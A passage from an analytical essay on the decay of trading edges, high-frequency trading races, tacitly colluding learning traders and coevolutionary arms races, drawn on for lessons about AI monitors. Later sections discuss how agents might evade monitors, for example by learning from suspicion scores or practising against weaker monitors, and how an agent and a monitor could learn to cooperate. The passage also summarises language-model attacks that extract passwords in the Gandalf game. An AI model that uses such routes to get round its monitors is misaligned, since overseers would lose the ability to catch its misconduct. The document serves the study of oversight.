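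The overfitting measures included the number of operations in a strategy's formula and how much its Sharpe ratio changed after removing a random tenth of the stocks, or the 0.1% of observations that had helped the strategy most. The arbitrage measures recorded how easily large investors could trade the strategy, based on how big and liquid its stocks were and how long it held them.

| What the regression included | Share of the differences in decay explained |
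|---|---|
| Publication year | 30% |
| Overfitting signs | 15% |
| Arbitrage measures | 11% |
| Publication year and overfitting signs | 45% |
| All three | 47% |

Once all three were in the regression, the arbitrage measures were no longer statistically significant, but the other two were. Strategies lost about 5 percentage points more of their original Sharpe ratio with each later year of publication. Researchers may have run out of genuine predictors and searched harder, turning up false ones, or hedge funds may have become quicker to copy published predictors. Falck and colleagues conclude that both contribute.

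Their regressions explain why some strategies lost more than others, not why the average strategy lost 43%. If arbitrage by competitors had taken 30% from every strategy, it would account for most of the average loss but none of the differences between strategies. The result is therefore compatible with McLean and Pontiff's estimate that informed trading caused a loss of at least 32 percentage points.

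The timing of the decay also supports overfitting less than it first seems to. Falck and colleagues found that performance began to drop about a year and a half before publication, possibly too quickly for new capital to have caused it. But overfitted returns should disappear when the original data end. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, the data ended almost five years before publication on average, and returns hardly changed in the next twelve months. Traders reading drafts before publication would explain the delay better, a possibility Falck and colleagues mention.

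Lucky timing can also inflate a track record. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold to pension funds and other large investors between 2009 and 2025. Sellers advertise these products with a backtest, a simulation of what the rules would have earned in the past. At a standard volatility of 10%, the average annual return fell from 4.1% in the simulated twelve months before launch to 1.0% in the first twelve months of live operation, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10.

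Much of this fall came from the conditions at launch. Institutions often launched a strategy after its category had done unusually well, and the fifth of strategies launched in the hottest conditions deteriorated by over four percentage points more than the fifth launched in the coldest. When Liu compared each strategy with others in its category, its backtest barely predicted its live performance. The number of similar products launched in the same year, a rough measure of crowding, didn't predict the average loss.

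These results come from real products. The strategies' own rules had contributed little of the return that disappeared, so it would be a mistake to read the three-quarters loss within a year as a half-life of about six months. The sample also covers rule-based strategies in general and doesn't isolate those that use AI.

### What survives, and who can collect it

Many published trading strategies have a real edge and keep part of it. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) tested 153 factors, or return-predicting characteristics, in 93 countries. According to Liu's summary, most held up outside the original data, although the strongest weakened after publication. *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* (Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden, 2025) used prices up to 2023 and found that the average alpha of 177 published strategies shrank substantially but stayed clearly positive.

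One explanation is that some of these returns compensate investors for risk. If a portfolio earns more because it loses heavily in recessions, reading about it gives investors no reason to buy more of it, so its return would persist after publicity even if no one had an edge. The other usual explanations are trading costs and limits on short selling.

Gonçalves and colleagues also point out that investors who already hold the market index must decide how much of their money to move into a new strategy before they know how well it will do. But the standard way of calculating alpha implicitly uses the split that was best in hindsight.

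Dividing money between the market and a strategy based on the strategy's past returns can be expensive, even if the strategy still makes money. Suppose the market returns 6% above cash with 15% volatility, and an uncorrelated strategy has returned 7% above cash with 10% volatility. The split with the highest Sharpe ratio on that record puts 72% in the strategy. If the strategy's return then falls by 58%, to 2.9%, the best share drops to 52%. Moving to that share would give a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for the market alone. Keeping 72% in the strategy would give only 0.45, losing about half of the improvement.

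In the data, the median best share was 62% before publication and 36% afterwards, and a strategy's share in one period poorly predicted its share in the next. When Gonçalves and colleagues used only the split an investor could have calculated at the time, the average alpha after publication was close to zero, and 47.5% of the strategies had a negative alpha, compared with 12.4% when the split was calculated in hindsight. Allowing for the decay in earlier strategies made little difference.

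The difference between the two average alphas has a p-value of about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The finding also applies to investors who add one strategy at a time. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that investors who combine many strategies, and make smaller bets than past returns alone would suggest, can do much better than the market.

### A language model that trades on the news

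Most published predictors date from a time when people had to read a study and program its rule themselves. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested a strategy that anyone with access to a language model could copy. They asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 news headlines was good or bad for the company's stock price, then bought the stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

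Prices usually jumped before anyone could trade on the headline, but they kept drifting in the same direction for a day or two. For news released overnight, a portfolio that traded at the next market opening earned 0.34% a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. More capable models achieved higher Sharpe ratios from the same headlines. The ratio was 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and negative for GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT, an older language model.

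The edge shrank over the period. Lopez-Lira and Tang give these Sharpe ratios in their October 2025 version, from which the half-lives follow:

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Half-life implied by the fall from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 9 months |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 18 months |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 9 months |

The ratio fell by a factor of 5.4, or 2.4 halvings, in the 28 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, which gives a half-life of about 12 months. Leaving out the first quarter lengthens the half-life only to 13 months.

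The late 2021 and 2024 Sharpe ratios in this calculation are both uncertain. If daily returns are independent, a Sharpe ratio estimated from one quarter of data has a standard error of about 2, and one estimated from five months has a standard error of about 1.5. The true ratio in late 2021 could easily have been 4 or 9, and the 2024 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Because the decline coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that traders' growing use of language models caused it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so 11 of the 12 months in the 2022 figure came before it. ChatGPT's adoption therefore cannot explain the fall from 6.54 to 3.68, which is more than half the total drop. Other language models may have contributed, since GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022 and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that asset managers sharply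 increased their use of generative AI that year. The researchers call their evidence suggestive and acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have played a part.

The strategy was also simulated throughout. It used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so nobody could have earned the returns shown for 2021 and 2022 with it. Using the same model to score every headline does help in measuring decay, because the falling returns then reflect changes in the market or the news rather than in the model.

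Trading costs would have ended the profits well before the edge disappeared. Over the whole period, a cost of 0.1% per round trip lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.97 to 1.29, a drop of 1.68. Subtracting a similar amount from the 2024 ratio would make it negative. If the ratio started at 6.54 and halved every 12 months, the same deduction would eliminate the profit after about two years, even though the ratio before costs would never reach zero. As with the published predictors, more of the edge survived where trading was difficult. After bad news, small companies' shares kept falling, while shares in the largest third of companies showed no further drift.

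### A formula for decay under AI competition

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, offer a formula for how AI adoption shortens the life of an edge:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ), where δ = Nφρa / λ.

Here h is the half-life in months, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The other symbols are:

- **θ:** the rate at which the edge decays each month without AI traders.
- **δ:** the extra decay that AI traders cause.
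- **N:** the number of investment institutions in the market.
- **φ:** the share of them that use AI to predict returns.
- **ρ:** how similar the AI systems' signals are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.
- **a:** how aggressively the institutions trade on a signal.
- **λ:** how far a given volume of orders moves the price.

The similarity term, ρ, is the most useful part of the model. If a thousand funds use AI systems that find different patterns, ρ is close to zero and each edge lasts almost as long as before, but funds that train similar models on the same data find the same mispricing at once and remove it together. The formula divides δ by λ, so it also predicts that edges last longer in thin markets, where orders move prices further. McLean and Pontiff's results for illiquid stocks are consistent with this, although Meng and Chen say thin markets speed up the decay.

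The paper sets θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. With 70% of institutions using AI and a similarity of 0.6, it reports a half-life of 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. For the formula to produce 18 months, δ must be about 0.027, so AI traders would have to cause more than twice as much decay as everything else combined.

If the other terms stay fixed, these numbers imply a half-life of 27 months when 35% of institutions use AI, 18 months at 70% and 14 months at 100%. Each new adopter therefore shortens the half-life by less than the one before. Meng and Chen write that the half-life shortens faster as adoption rises, but this contradicts their proof that it is a convex, decreasing function of adoption.

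The 18-month figure is an assumption, not a finding. The paper's summary of its parameters lists 18 months as an estimate from recent trading strategies, and Meng and Chen calculate δ from it. Putting that δ back into the formula must therefore return 18 months.

Meng and Chen present calibrated simulations as empirical validation. They generated artificial portfolios with statistical properties similar to those in US regulatory filings, and found that the portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. They also simulated hedge fund returns, calibrated to match a fall in half-life from about 60 months to 18. These simulations show that the model can reproduce the pattern Meng and Chen expected, but they don't test whether real funds followed it. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between AI adoption and decay.

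They attribute the longer half-life before AI to McLean and Pontiff, but that study contains no half-life, and the decay it measured doesn't follow one. With a half-life of 58 months starting at publication, the average predictor would have kept 87% of its return over the first two years and 70% in the third. McLean and Pontiff measured about 65% and 30%. Between years 5 and 13, the share would have kept shrinking and averaged 29%, while the measured share after year 5 was 42%.

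The measured decay also includes the effect of human traders who read the studies. A rate based on it can serve as a benchmark for markets before AI, but it doesn't show how long an edge would last without competition. The comparison between 18 months and five to seven years therefore lacks a measured half-life for the earlier period, and its figure for the later period is only an input to Meng and Chen's model.

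## Trading firms that stay ahead while their edges vanish

Studies of decay after publication track strategies, but a firm can replace a fading strategy with another. Whether the firm keeps its position among its rivals depends on what they are competing over. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, are a useful case because researchers can directly measure how quickly they react, which is one source of their advantage.

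### A speed race that leaves the prize intact

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Their prices move together over an hour or a minute but are almost uncorrelated over a few thousandths of a second. When the futures price jumps, a trader can make an almost certain profit by selling the futures and buying the fund before the fund's price catches up.

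The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. If the decline was steady, the duration halved about every 19 months. At that rate, a firm that needed 50 milliseconds to trade could have caught the typical opportunity in 2005 but would have missed it from about the end of 2006. Yet Budish and colleagues found that the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout the period. There were about a thousand opportunities a day on average, together worth around $75 million a year, and their number rose and fell with market volatility.

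Firms paid a great deal for small gains in speed. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by reducing the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

All this spending didn't reduce the profit available, because that profit comes from price jumps, which the firms' speed doesn't affect. When the futures price jumps, market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell, are left with out-of-date offers in the New York fund. Every fast firm sees this at the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and the others send orders to take it, which traders call sniping. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so whichever arrives first wins. If six equally fast firms are racing, the one that posted the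 offer has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time, and doubling every firm's speed doesn't change those odds.

Traders who copy a published predictor use up its return. Price jumps are different because nobody can bid away the profit from a jump that hasn't happened yet, so each one creates a new chance to profit. The firms are in a Red Queen race, in which they must keep improving just to hold their position, but whoever is ahead at the time of a jump still makes money.

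Market makers cover their sniping losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race. The trading firms may not get rich from it either, because competition dissipates their net profits in the model, as *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises it. A firm can therefore lead in revenue for years while spending most of that revenue on keeping its lead.

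The lead also depends on the exchange's rules. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges process orders in batches, for example once a second. In their model, a one-millisecond advantage would be worth a thousandth as much as it is now, and firms that saw the same jump would have to compete on price. The fastest firm would lose most of its advantage even if no rival caught up.

### Who wins the races

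Standard market data show successful orders but not the ones that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), the records contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They showed about 71,000 races a day.

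The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The exchange's own computers add small random delays, and in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived after the first losing one. Six firms won 82% of the races but also accounted for 87% of the losses. Even these firms could not count on winning any particular race, and they differed from the rest of the market mainly because they were fast enough to compete in so many.

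The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later, but together the races added up to about £140,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that similar races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Their records cover only nine weeks, which is too short to show whether the same six firms stayed on top.

### Whether the fastest firms keep earning more

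Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency firms from 2010 to 2014. They used Swedish regulatory records that identify who made each trade in 25 large stocks. They estimated a firm's reaction time from cases where someone took one of its standing offers and the firm then placed an aggressive order in the same stock. They ranked the firms each month by their quickest responses.

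After adjustment for inventory and trading style, firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day from these stocks, those ranked second to fifth earned about 26,300, and the fastest earned about 51,000. Once the regression included rank, reaction time no longer had a statistically significant effect. The fastest firms captured more trades but didn't clearly earn more per krona traded.

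The leading firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five nearly caught up with it. A firm that had stayed at the leader's 2010 speed would probably have dropped out of the top five. Over the same years, firms earned less per krona traded, but they traded more, and revenue per firm stayed roughly level.

Baron and colleagues ranked the firms afresh each month, so the revenue gap alone doesn't show that the same firms stayed ahead. They tested this separately by measuring how well a firm's results in one period predicted its results in the next. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a firm's position relative to the others carried over completely, and 0 would mean not at all. For revenue, the coefficient was 0.235 from one day to the next and 0.631 from one month to the next.

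The monthly coefficient is probably higher than the daily one because luck hides lasting differences between firms on any single day but mostly averages out over a month. If leads shrank by three-quarters every day, one month's results would barely predict the next month's. If the differences between firms were permanent and only luck varied, averaging over 21 trading days would raise the coefficient to about 0.87. The measured coefficient is 0.631, which suggests that leads last much longer than a few days but shift over months.

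Changes at the Stockholm exchange provide some evidence that speed causes the higher earnings. The exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012. Three firms moved up the speed ranking around these upgrades and four moved down. Revenue rose in both groups but rose more for the firms that moved up, though seven firms are too few to establish that speed was the cause.

In its first month in a stock, a new entrant earned about 1,900 kronor a day less from it than established firms did, and in its second month about 3,050 less. Entrants also reacted more slowly, and their chance of abandoning the stock was about 1.4 percentage points higher on each day of the first month, which would add up to roughly a quarter of entrants over 21 trading days. Baron and colleagues point to trade secrets, and to employment contracts that stop staff from taking their knowledge to a competitor, as possible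 reasons. A newcomer that buys a fast connection may still need experience to use it well.

Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found much the same in US futures in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (2014). Over two years, high-frequency firms' total revenue did not decline after adjusting for volatility and trading volume. The top firms kept outperforming, while new entrants earned less and left sooner. Futures trading is zero-sum before fees, and the high-frequency firms that mainly took other traders' offers made about 45% of their revenue from other high-frequency firms, so they were beating fast, skilled opponents as well as slow ones.

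The Swedish records include revenue but not costs, so we can't calculate profits from them. Public filings from a few large trading firms show profits of 27% to 65% of trading revenue, so competition had not eliminated their profits in the way the Budish model predicts. But these were established companies, and the filings don't cover firms that invested in speed and failed.

### Skill that lasts when investors' returns do not

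High-frequency firms mostly trade their own money. When a fund manages other people's money, its investors can stop benefiting from the manager's edge while the manager keeps earning from it. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, 2004) explains how. In its model, managers differ in skill, and investors judge that skill from past returns. Good returns attract more money, but they are harder for a larger fund to earn, because its own trades move prices and only so much money can be invested in its best ideas.

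Suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% a year with a very small fund, loses one percentage point of that for every $1 billion under management, and charges a 1% fee. At $1 billion, investors still earn 5 − 1 − 1 = 3% more than the market, so more people invest. The fund stops growing at $4 billion, where the extra return after fees is zero. The manager now collects $40 million a year in fees, although investors do no better than with an index fund.

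If the manager's edge later falls from 5% to 3%, investors trail the market by 2% a year until enough of them leave. The fund shrinks to $2 billion, the extra return goes back to zero and the manager's income halves. Since the extra return is zero both before and after the change, in this model the manager's skill shows up in the size of the fund.

The evidence on funds is mixed. Mark Carhart found in 1997 that good performance by actively managed mutual funds generally did not predict good performance later. This fits the model, but the same result would appear if no manager had any skill. For hedge funds, Ravi Jagannathan, Alexey Malakhov and Dmitry Novikov reported in 2010 that strong performance tended to persist, and weak performance much less so. They adjusted for funds that drop out of the databases, because a sample of only surviving funds makes performance look more persistent than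 it is.

Berk and Green's mechanism may work slowly in hedge funds, many of which restrict when investors can join or leave. In *Hedge Funds: Performance, Risk, and Capital Formation* (2008), William Fung and colleagues studied funds that invest in hedge funds and found that a minority consistently earned alpha. These funds attracted more money than the rest, and the inflows reduced their ability to keep earning alpha.

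### Learning traders that hold back

Berk and Green assume that investors compete until no extra return is left. Trading algorithms that learn from experience may not compete fully. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such algorithms in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

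In the basic set-up, two programs trade a new asset in each period, and both know its true value. The more they buy of an underpriced asset, the more they push up its price, which reduces both programs' profits. If each program maximises its own profit given what the other does, both trade aggressively. They would earn more in total if both held back, but each could then gain by trading more than the other.

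The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them that they have a rival. Each keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every trade size in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. After each trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

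Dou and colleagues set α, the weight given to the latest result, to 0.01 and ρ, the weight given to future profits, to 0.95. At first the programs mostly chose actions at random, then increasingly picked the action with the highest estimate.

They learned to hold back. When there was little random trading in the market, their profits ended up about 10% above the competitive level. This gain was about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happened.

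The programs trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately. If it moved too much, usually because someone traded aggressively, both punish this by trading aggressively for a period or two, then return to caution. The researchers tested this by inserting unexpected orders. An order equal to about 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same punishment. When the programs could no longer see the last price, their extra profit fell to zero.

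**Lessons from bad luck.** Under other market conditions, prices are a poor guide to what the rival did. Random trading may swamp the programs' orders, or too few investors may be trading with little attention to news about an asset's value. The programs also hold back under these conditions, but because bad luck puts them off aggressive trades. When an aggressive trade coincides with bad luck, the program loses a lot of money, lowers its estimate of the trade's profit, and rarely tries it again. After good luck, it repeats the trade until the estimate comes back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and aggressive trades are affected most because their results vary most.

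The two mechanisms differ in how well they would withstand a smarter rival. The researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period. Under the price mechanism, it gained at first, but both programs then lost money during the punishment. In the noisy market, it gained at the other program's expense, and the other program did not react. A trader with a better learning method could keep exploiting a rival that does not react.

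In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that firms are unlikely to upgrade in this way, because rivals would upgrade too and leave everyone with minimal profits. The speed race is evidence against this. Trading firms would have been better off if all of them had stopped buying faster connections, but each firm gained by buying one, so they kept buying them.

Other features of the simulations limit how far their results apply to real markets. Most used programs with identical settings. As the number of traders increased from two to nine, they eventually captured a smaller share of possible cartel profits. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods in a market whose basic conditions never changed. If each period lasted a millisecond, learning would take between roughly one trading day and eight and a half years. Firms could train their programs in a simulator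 instead, but the simulated rivals would have to behave like the real ones.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the noisy market, where the programs are just making a mistake that happens to benefit them both. It doesn't affect the finding that two learners adapted to each other for millions of rounds without competing away all of their profits.

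### How far markets resemble monitoring

A trading edge can shrink gradually as more rivals copy it, but a monitor can fail as soon as one agent finds a way around it. The same method may then work at once for every other copy of that agent. The half-lives of trading edges are therefore a poor guide to how long a monitor will last. Sudden failure after months of steady performance is more plausible for a monitor than for a widely traded strategy.

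Traders also find out sooner when a method has stopped working. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, who put its success rate at 50.75%. With equal stakes, it takes about 18,000 independent trades to distinguish that rate from coin-tossing with reasonable confidence, and a high-volume firm can make that many quickly. A monitor's developer has no such record of the monitor's failures, and staged tests cover only the methods the testers have thought of, so a company that plans to replace each monitor as it decays may not know when to do so.

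Secrecy protects an established trading firm from imitators, and it could protect a leading monitoring company in the same way. But evaders also keep their methods secret, which prevents the company from learning what it needs to fix.

The greatest difference is in how much harm a single loss can do. Over a million independent trades with equal stakes, a 50.75% success rate produces about 15,000 more wins than losses, and luck typically shifts that margin by only about 1,000, so the firm is almost certain to come out ahead. A monitor that catches 99.9% of attempts succeeds far more often, but it has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 1,000 independent attempts. If one miss can cause a catastrophe, catching the other 999 doesn't make up for it.

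A developer can improve those odds by shutting an agent down the first time the monitor catches it. If a single miss is enough to do the damage, each agent then has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. But if 1,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%. Trading firms have little need for such a rule because they can afford to lose nearly half their bets.

The evidence on lasting leads among trading firms applies best to competition between companies that build monitors. Experience, skilled staff and trade secrets could keep the same company ahead through many generations of products. But a customer could not infer from that lead whether the company's monitor can withstand the agents it oversees.

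The speed race is relevant wherever the first to act takes everything, such as when a defender tries to fix a software flaw before an attacker uses it. Both sides can get faster for years without changing who usually wins. In monitoring, the developer can do something similar to the batch auction by holding each risky action until the monitor has finished checking it, so the agent gains nothing by being faster.

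Berk and Green argue that fund returns can hide a manager's skill, and counts of undetected misconduct can similarly hide improvements in a company's AI monitor. Suppose the monitor's miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the company responds by giving its agents work that creates twice as many chances for misconduct. If the agents misbehave as often per chance as before, the number of undetected cases stays the same. An observer who counted only those cases would wrongly conclude that the monitor had not improved.

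Collusion through price punishment carries over less easily to a monitor and an agent. The traders in the simulations shared profits that came from other investors, but a monitor and an agent with directly opposed goals have no joint profit to protect. In practice, their goals may partly overlap. If training penalises the monitor for false alarms and rewards the agent for finishing tasks, both gain when the monitor intervenes less. The simulations don't test whether a monitor and an agent would learn to cooperate for that reason.

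Learning from bad luck could affect monitoring tests more directly. An agent that happened to get caught the first few times it tried a form of misconduct might stop trying, even if it would usually work. The monitor would then look stronger than it is. Before concluding that a monitor has won, testers could repeat the experiment with several newly trained agents, some of which would have better luck with the same method and keep using it.

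## Simulated arms races between evolving programs

In a simulation, researchers can save every competitor and later match any two of them, which they can't do with traders in a real market. Computer scientists have studied coevolution this way since about 1990. They have found that opponents can gradually erase a lead, but that a large enough lead can last because the losing side has nothing left to learn from.

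### How a coevolution experiment runs

In 1990, Daniel Hillis tried to evolve good sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. He evolved a second population of lists to test them on, instead of using random lists, and rewarded the lists that the networks failed to sort. As the networks improved, the lists became harder. This produced much better networks, as Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge recount in *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021).

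Most later experiments follow the same loop. The researcher starts with two populations, such as attackers and defenders, and plays each member against a sample from the other population. Members that win more often leave more offspring, which are copies with small random changes, and the process repeats with the next generation.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge used a simple game in which each competitor is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the string with more ones wins. Each of the two populations had 25 strings, which started as all zeros and each played five opponents per generation. Reproduction depended only on wins and losses, but the researchers could also count the ones, a direct measure of skill that real contests lack. When mutation favoured neither side, both populations reached the maximum of 100 ones. Mutation without selection would have left them at about 50.

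### Testing against earlier generations

When evenly matched opponents improve together, win rates stay near 50% and hide both sides' progress, which is known as the Red Queen effect. Scores can also rise without any lasting improvement, as when a rock-paper-scissors population moves towards scissors while its opponents favour paper. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) describe graphs of such scores over time as effectively meaningless, because each point is measured against different opponents.

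Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a remedy in 1995. After the run ends, the researcher plays the best member of each generation against the best opponent from every earlier generation. If a defender from generation 300 beats attackers from generation 200, and beats those from generation 100 by even more, defence has probably progressed. Wins over recent generations but losses to older ones suggest cycling.

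Real results are seldom so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots of this kind. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork of wins and losses. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can also produce this patchwork, which some researchers had taken as a sign of cycling.

Beating old opponents also doesn't guarantee success against new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against opponents the population has never met. They wrote that no competitive coevolution experiment had yet shown long-term global progress. Most often, populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. A monitor that stops every attack in its developer's archive has made historical progress, but the next attacker may use a method that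 isn't in the archive.

### Three ways a race stalls

The first is cycling, which game theory predicts for contests like rock-paper-scissors. When Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players, they completed a full cycle about every 40 generations. Faster adaptation, through stronger selection or more mutation, generally shortened the cycle but did not make the players any better.

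Populations can also lose skills they have stopped using. If attackers give up a method because every defender stops it, a defender that can no longer stop it scores as well as one that can. Random changes then gradually erode the skill until the old method works again. The usual remedy is a "hall of fame", which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997. It stores the best member of each generation, and competitors must play these old champions as well as their current opponents. Because the archive grows with every generation, later versions keep only the members that add something new.

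Disengagement happens when one population wins every contest. All its members then have perfect scores and all their opponents have zero, so selection can't favor better programs in either population, and both drift at random.

Cartlidge and Bullock showed this in an earlier paper, *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), using the game of ones and zeros. They biased mutation so that, without selection, one population would average 75 ones and the other 50. In a typical run, the populations disengaged for about 25 generations and later for about 250. The favoured side kept winning during these periods, but both sides got worse, falling back towards 75 and 50 ones. The longer period ended only when a rare, large mutation let the weaker side catch up.

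How long such a lead lasts depends heavily on its size. If strings drift independently around averages of 75 and 50, a string from the weaker side has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of matching or beating one from the stronger side. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge also tried a stronger bias, under which the populations would drift towards 75 and 25. By the same calculation, the chance is then less than one in a trillion. Luck could therefore end the smaller lead within hundreds of generations, but would practically never end one twice as large.

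### When a large lead protects itself

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, have a similar problem. One neural network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the gradient, which indicates how small changes to its images would alter the discriminator's verdict. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that under common conditions this gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. With the original training objective, its size is less than

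M × ε / (1 − ε),

where ε measures how far the discriminator is from a perfect one, and M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to changes in its settings. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 11.

They also froze a generator at three stages of its training and trained a new discriminator against each version. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy every time, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even at the last stage, when the generated images were very good, so the losing side's learning signal can disappear when that side is strong.

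GAN developers can give the generator a different objective that provides a stronger training signal when it is losing. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, reports that this reduces the problem but makes training less stable. Developers can also pause the discriminator's training, since they control both networks. A company defending a real system has no reason to stop improving its defences so that attackers can catch up.

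A large lead can therefore be easier to keep than a small one, because the weaker side gets less feedback to learn from. An agent that evades a monitor one time in ten can compare its successes with its failures and do more of what worked. If the monitor catches every attempt and the agent learns only that it was caught, the agent can't tell which attempt came closest. A lead in speed may have a similar effect. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists mismatched rates of evolution as a second common cause of disengagement.

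This protection fails if the weaker side can learn in some other way. For example, if an agent can see a monitor's suspicion scores, it can tell which of its failed attempts came closer to succeeding. The agent could also practise against an older or weaker monitor, or the agent's developer could replace it with a model that has become more capable through unrelated training.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) provide some evidence on the value of feedback. They had a language model write attack programs for a game called Gandalf, in which another language model guards a password behind one of seven levels of defence. An attack succeeds only if it recovers the exact password. In the simplest version of their method, they showed the model its last program and how well it had done, and had the model try to improve it. In a control version, they showed it the program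 but not the result.

| Defence level | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with feedback | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Attack success rate without feedback | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model's general knowledge was enough for the first two levels, but it needed feedback to do well on the next four. The levels also got progressively harder, so an attacker could learn from easy defences before it faced hard ones. Even so, none of the methods produced an attack that beat level 7, which combines the safeguards from levels 3 to 6, although the model found attacks that worked against each safeguard separately. Practising against other defences may therefore not be enough if the final defence requires several skills at once.

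Disengagement also has a cost for the leader, which stops improving because it has no failures to learn from. Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy in *Caring versus Sharing* was to reward members of the leading population for losing sometimes. If x is a member's score as a fraction of the best score in its population, its reward is

2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ is between 0.5 and 1. With λ = 1, the best scorer gets the highest reward. With λ = 0.75, the highest reward of 1 goes to a member that wins three-quarters as often as the best scorer, which itself gets only 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the best scorer gets nothing.

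A repeat of the run that switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250 avoided the long disengagement, and both populations stayed at a higher level. When λ was set too low, the populations plateaued at mediocre play. A developer who trains a monitor against simulated attackers therefore has reason to keep those attackers competitive. Once the monitor is in use, however, the developer wants real attackers to learn as little as possible from each failure.

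### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), researchers from MIT and the company Sakana AI used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game introduced in 1984. The programs run in a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells, which executes one instruction from each program in turn. The programs share this memory, so they can overwrite each other's code. The goal is to crash the others and be the last program running.

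Two programs in a battle compete for two points, which are spread evenly over the battle's duration. The programs still running at each moment share that moment's points. A program that crashes its opponent halfway through and survives to the end gets 1.5 points, and its opponent gets 0.5. Each score is an average over 20 battles with random starting positions.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the first programs and then proposed changes to them. The search grouped programs by how many processes they ran and how much of the memory they used, and kept the best program in each group. Performance fell when the search kept only the single best program overall, presumably because some mediocre programs lead to better ones later.

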